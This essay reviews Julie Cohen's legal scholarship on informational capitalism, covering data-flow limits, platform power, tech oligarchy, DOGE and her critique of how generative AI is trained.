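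Cohen went further in 2019, starting with why existing rules fail. Consent does not work, because companies write vague notices and often do not know how they will use the data. European law also restricts companies to purposes compatible with the one for which they collected the data. But if a grocery chain's records may be used only for food marketing, that limit has to apply to the records wherever they go and to every inference anyone draws from them, and checking compliance would require still more surveillance. Simple prohibitions have a similar weakness, because software that may not use race can infer it from purchases of hair products.

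She therefore wanted rules about design. A city can prevent people from sleeping on a park bench by adding dividers, without consulting them, and she thought the law could likewise make some uses of data impossible or difficult. It could set fixed limits, perhaps varied at random, on how much data passes between devices and apps, as low-flow showerheads limit water. It could also ban the transfer of some data altogether, as countries ban certain agricultural imports to keep out invasive species. She thought differential privacy, which adds statistical noise so that researchers can study a data set without identifying the people in it, was useful but insufficient. It doesn't protect data at the point where a person's own device or an outside app connects to a platform.

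Cohen extended the argument to decisions about people. A doctor choosing a treatment needs detailed information, but Cohen suggested that for credit or disability benefits, broad categories and a "good-enough" decision may respect applicants more than a precise calculation of what each deserves. Applicants whose needs are unusually great for their category would be worse off, and she did not say how to compensate them.

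Cohen argues that gaps can become enforceable rules, provided regulators acquire the technical skill to audit systems and the law makes collecting data more expensive. The affected public should also have a say, sometimes collectively, in how organizations read and classify them. She called this operational accountability. She did not supply a unit of measurement. An inspector can measure the water from a showerhead, but there is no agreed amount of personal data, or of inference, at which a person has too little breathing room.

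A cruder rule is possible without one. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which became law in 2022, bars the largest platforms from combining personal data from their main services with data from their other services unless the user consents. This creates a recognizable gap between systems, but a platform can close it by getting the kind of consent that Cohen thinks does not work.

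## What does she mean by informational capitalism, and what is law's part in it?

Rules that keep data sets apart do little unless courts and agencies can make platforms follow them. In *Between Truth and Power*, Cohen (2019) asked why courts and agencies so often can't, and argued that law had helped create the platforms' power.

Cohen took the term "informational capitalism" from the sociologist Manuel Castells, who in the 1990s distinguished capitalism from informationalism. Capitalism organizes production around private profit. Informationalism raises output by processing knowledge and data, much as industrialism raised it with machines and cheap energy. Informational capitalism combines the two, so that profit and power depend on controlling information and its flows. Factories and warehouses remain, but companies with the right data increasingly decide how they run. In *Public Utility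 for What?* (2026), Cohen gave the example of Amazon and China's Alibaba, whose commercial and shipping data changed how goods travel around the world and led to new networks of private hubs and delivery fleets.

Cohen also draws heavily on the economic historian Karl Polanyi. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), he argued that governments had created the market economy of nineteenth-century England. Nobody produces land, labor or money for sale, so it took enclosure acts, poor-law reform and the gold standard to make people trade them like ordinary goods. The results were harsh enough that society pushed back with factory laws and trade unions, which Polanyi called a countermovement. Cohen sees a comparable transformation today, as companies turn knowledge into property, represent labor, land and money as data, and move buying and selling onto platforms. She ends her book by asking what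 kind of countermovement might follow.

### How lawyers help build the new economy

In Cohen's account, a company with a new business model looks for rights it can enforce, powers it can use over others and immunity from lawsuits. Its lawyers press these claims in court and before agencies, and those institutions change as they respond. She thinks the common view that law lags behind technology misses most of what lawyers do.

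Websites' immunity for what their users post, for example, comes from litigation as well as from Congress. Congress enacted the provision now known as Section 230 in 1996, but its text left room to argue that a service that knew about a defamatory post and left it up could still be liable, as a bookseller might be. America Online's lawyers persuaded a federal appeals court to reject that reading in 1997, and other courts followed.

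Cohen's thesis is persuasive as history but hard to test. If law counts as building the economy both when a statute helps platforms and when no statute restrains them, it is difficult to say what would count against her. Europe has had stricter data protection law than the United States since the 1990s, yet the same American companies dominate its markets. Weak enforcement may explain this, or the companies may have grown too large at home for European rules to matter much. The comparison is rough, but it still suggests that a country's own legal choices matter less than the thesis implies.

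### The biopolitical public domain

In copyright law, the public domain consists of works that anyone may use because nobody owns them. Americans have also used the phrase for federal land open to settlers, although other people often lived there already. Cohen's "biopolitical public domain" is the pool of personal data that companies treat as raw material they are free to take. "Biopolitical" comes from Foucault's work on how authorities manage populations through statistics. The word fits because a company usually cares less about one customer than about patterns across millions.

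Suppose a woman records her runs with an app (the example is not Cohen's), and the developer has added a platform's ready-made code for maps and logins. As Cohen explained in 2026, platforms give developers such code and use it to collect data about the app's users. They add the data to existing profiles, which they use to choose what people see. The runner doesn't own the fact that she ran five miles, because American copyright law does not protect facts, and she has probably accepted terms that allow the collection. The platform pays her nothing, combines her record with other runners' records, and charges advertisers to reach people who may soon want a knee brace.

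The platform's terms forbid a rival or a university researcher from copying the same data. Trade secret law protects the profiles if their secrecy makes them valuable and the platform takes reasonable care to keep them secret. Passwords and technical limits block automated collection, and computer crime law may punish anyone who evades them. The platform therefore controls the runner's data almost as if it owned them, although no legislature voted to give it that control.

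These protections can substitute for each other. A federal appeals court held in 2019, and again in 2022, that a small analytics company, hiQ, had probably not broken federal computer crime law by copying profiles that LinkedIn's members had made public. LinkedIn still won later in 2022, when a trial judge found that hiQ had breached the site's user agreement.

The comparison with land is imperfect because the runner still has her route and times, whereas a villager who lost access to a common could no longer graze a cow there. Cohen accepts that many people can use the same data at once. The injury must therefore come mainly from what the platform does with the data, such as the modulation she described in 2013, and she had found that harm difficult to measure.

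### Why courts and agencies struggle

Cohen argues that courts developed around harms like a factory boiler explosion and deal badly with the harms data systems cause. Victims of an explosion knew who they were, and a court could estimate what they had lost. A faulty data system may slightly raise the chance that each of a million people will pay too much for insurance, and most of them will never find out. Companies' standard contracts make a remedy even harder to get by requiring customers to go to private arbitration one at a time, where a small claim isn't worth bringing.

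A Supreme Court decision in 2021, two years after the book, supports her. TransUnion, a credit bureau, had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. The Court let them seek damages over those files only if TransUnion had sent their reports to outside businesses, which it had done for 1,853 of them. It held that the risk alone of someone seeing the other files was not a concrete enough injury.

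Cohen thinks agencies have related difficulties, which she described in her 2016 article on the regulatory state and then in the book. Antitrust officials look for power within a defined market, often by studying prices, but a platform can link several markets and charge its users nothing. Disclosure rules are designed for people who lack information, but many people have more than they can sort through. A flawed scoring system may also create a danger that remains only a probability for years.

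Regulators have tried closer supervision. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion and ordered it to create an independent privacy committee. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls the company, had to certify its compliance every quarter. In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia* (2025), Cohen noted that one commissioner dissented because the order left Zuckerberg's power intact, and that in 2023 the agency accused the company of repeatedly violating the order.

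Cohen draws the contrast with the industrial era too sharply. Environmental and drug regulators have dealt with uncertain, widely spread risks for decades, and she relied on environmental law herself in 2026. The older institutions may have more useful tools than she suggests in the book, and may mainly lack the authority or will to apply them to data.

### Kapczynski's comparison with Zuboff

The best-known rival account is Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), which describes how technology companies profit by predicting and steering behavior. The Yale law professor Amy Kapczynski compared the two books in *The Law of Informational Capitalism* (2020) and clearly preferred Cohen's. She thought Zuboff focused so narrowly on threats to personal autonomy that she obscured monopoly, inequality and discrimination, and that she also failed to appreciate how much private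 power depends on law. Kapczynski saw Cohen's attention to law as the practical advantage of her approach, because people can reconsider an economy that rests on particular legal choices.

Kapczynski's main reservation is that Cohen did not emphasize laws that protect private power from later democratic change, including the law of takings, commercial speech and trade. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property, and the Supreme Court held in 1984 that a trade secret can be property, so a company may demand payment if a statute forces it to disclose one. Companies can also attack privacy statutes as limits on speech, as they successfully did in the Vermont pharmacy case. Some trade agreements restrict governments' power to demand a product's source code. The difference between Kapczynski and Cohen is partly one of emphasis, because in 2015 Cohen had criticized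 the growth of corporate speech rights. But it matters for reform, because courts might stop a legislature that accepted Cohen's whole diagnosis from acting on it.

### From better agencies to tech oligarchy

Cohen's practical response was the Redesigning the Governance Stack Project. Its publications include two preliminary concept papers she wrote with colleagues, one on regulatory monitoring (January 2024) and one on tools for more adaptable regulation (April 2025). In 2026 Cohen relied on the monitoring paper to argue that companies must disclose how they assemble their data, and that agencies need new powers to check. Her reason was that market participants and outside auditors had failed to ensure adequate disclosure in finance.

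By April 2025 the Trump administration was dismantling federal agencies through the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led in practice. Cohen's article later that year was correspondingly gloomier. She doubted that tools designed to hold corporations accountable could work against companies that a few very rich men personally control.

Cohen follows the political scientist Jeffrey Winters in defining oligarchs as people who command enormous wealth and can use it to defend or increase that wealth and their exclusive social position. Political elites need not be rich, so many are not oligarchs. Oligarchs also differ from capitalists, who use wealth for economic ends, with political effects, while oligarchs use it for political ends, with economic effects. In 2011 Winters classified the United States as a civil oligarchy, in which the very rich give up coercive power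 and rely on the legal system to protect their property. In what he called a sultanistic regime, one dominant figure protects the wealth of the other oligarchs. Cohen thinks tech oligarchs mix these types, since they hold board meetings and pay some taxes but run their companies much like personal kingdoms.

Corporate law lets some founders keep lasting control through dual-class stock. For example, if a founder owns 10 shares with ten votes each and the public owns 90 shares with one vote each, the founder can outvote everyone else by 100 to 90 with a tenth of the equity. Lawyers first developed the device for closely held firms, such as publishers, that wanted to raise money from the public. Google, Facebook and other technology companies later used it to keep their founders in charge.

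Cohen argues that these men also draw power from the infrastructure they own. Their companies store government records, carry public debate and direct the movement of goods, while collecting detailed data on everyone who depends on them. She considers this power broader than that of the Gilded Age tycoons, and harder to escape because it reaches across borders.

The account of founder control fits Zuckerberg much better than some of the others she names. Sundar Pichai of Google is a hired executive. Jeff Bezos now owns less than a tenth of Amazon, which has a single class of stock. Cohen concedes that someone can belong to the group without dual-class shares, but corporate law explains less with each exception she allows.

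### Do tech oligarchs want a smaller state?

Cohen argues that these men want the state rebuilt to suit them, though many of them call for deregulation and some have praised cryptocurrency as an escape from government money. They depend on the state's contracts, its legal protections and, in finance, its currency.

Decentralized finance, in which software is supposed to replace banks, is one of Cohen's two main cases. Few ordinary buyers want to master the technology, so they need digital wallets, exchanges and payment services, and venture investors can own and profit from each of these. The investors also need ordinary people to buy in and tokens to keep a measurable value in dollars. When Cohen wrote, Congress was close to letting companies other than banks issue stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. Her broader point about the new intermediaries holds up well, but the law Congress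 passed in July 2025 is narrower than she feared. Under it, a listed company outside finance needs a federal committee's unanimous approval to issue stablecoins.

Cohen's more ambitious case is DOGE, which fired staff and ended programs, but she thought its access to the systems that authorize payments and process personal data was more important. Whoever controls those systems can redirect the government without abolishing it. She also pointed to Palantir, a data company that Peter Thiel co-founded, which was working on a single database of the personal data that federal agencies hold. She concluded that DOGE's main purpose was to make government efficient for oligarchs.

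The access to data is well documented, but the purpose is harder to establish. Cohen relies partly on a plan by the writer Curtis Yarvin, whom Thiel has backed, to replace the existing government with one under a chief executive. DOGE resembled this plan, but could have done so without following it. Musk's public break with President Trump in June 2025, and the many feuds Cohen describes among the others, also make a common project less likely. She suggests that Thiel and the investor Marc Andreessen may be guiding events "in concert or by tacit agreement", which would be very hard to disprove. Her more cautious claim, that the United States is moving away from civil oligarchy toward something still uncertain, is easier to accept.

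There is also a case for letting platforms resist governments. Cohen cites Anupam Chander, Eric Goldman and Daphne Keller among scholars who worry that regulation can bring censorship and surveillance or split the internet along national lines. A platform that operates worldwide receives demands from both democracies and dictatorships, and a tool it builds to satisfy one government can be used to satisfy another. Cohen replies that the largest companies have the money and staff to obey different laws in different places, and already process copyright complaints and police requests in bulk. This does not answer the objection, because these scholars fear a company that can easily obey every government. Cohen's account of Washington in 2025 arguably strengthens their case, since few people who accept it would want to give that administration more power over online speech.

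### Generative AI and the pursuit of AGI

Cohen expects generative AI to reinforce the lead of the most powerful companies and states, because it requires huge data sets and concentrated computing power. This seems broadly right, though OpenAI was a startup when the largest platforms were already dominant, and it rose quickly with Microsoft's money.

She makes a much stronger claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. She describes the race to build it as an attempt to displace people and their moral commitments from the places where societies produce knowledge and make decisions. If AGI is expected to cure diseases and stabilize the climate, its promoters can treat public health and climate regulation as unnecessary. Teachers, judges and legislators would then have fewer chances to object. In her view, tech oligarchs are trying to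 define a human future "that they and they alone control".

Part of this is already happening. Cohen points out that basic research is moving from universities into companies that impose secrecy and can dismiss researchers whose findings they dislike. Her account of motives is weaker. She attributes much of the AGI project to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today, and names Andreessen among the people who developed that ideology in Silicon Valley. But his 2023 manifesto lists "existential risk", a central longtermist concern, among the ideas he opposes. Cohen mentions people who fear that advanced AI could kill everyone, but treats them mainly as a competing school within longtermism. She also sets aside whether AGI is achievable. That is reasonable in an article about power, but it leaves out the possibility that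 the oligarchs would lose control of what they build.

In 2026 Cohen turned to the data that developers use to train AI. Much of it comes from platforms designed to provoke engagement, and it includes advertising, influence campaigns and text written by other AI systems. Developers collect this material from the open internet but keep the details of their own data sets secret, much as platforms keep the runner's profile secret. Cohen blames the data especially for "simulation", her word for invented information that a model presents as fact, and "sociopathy", or amoral and antisocial output. She thinks that alignment, the developers' term for correcting a finished model, treats these symptoms without changing the data that causes them.

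A model trained on conspiracy theories will plausibly produce them sometimes. But Cohen offers no experiment comparing models trained on engagement-driven data with models trained on carefully curated data, so it is unclear how much the platforms cause models to produce conspiracy theories or invent citations. As she notes, a model can also invent a citation because its developers trained it to give confident answers.

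She also wrote about the "looming failure" of attempts to reach AGI by brute force, using ever more behavioral data. AI models have kept improving quickly since then, so progress seems unlikely to stall in general. Her narrower suggestion, that better data and a different kind of human involvement may matter more than the amount of data, could still be right.

Cohen's proposals go well beyond disclosure. She would restrict three kinds of training data, much as governments remove hazardous chemicals from supply chains: data about engagement patterns, data from paid promotion, and data from networks of fake accounts. She would also limit wasteful energy use and fund research into publicly maintained data sets. In a footnote, she says she thinks the First Amendment should not be a serious obstacle to this kind of economic regulation. But developers would almost certainly invoke it, and the Vermont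 decision gives them a reasonable chance of persuading a court.
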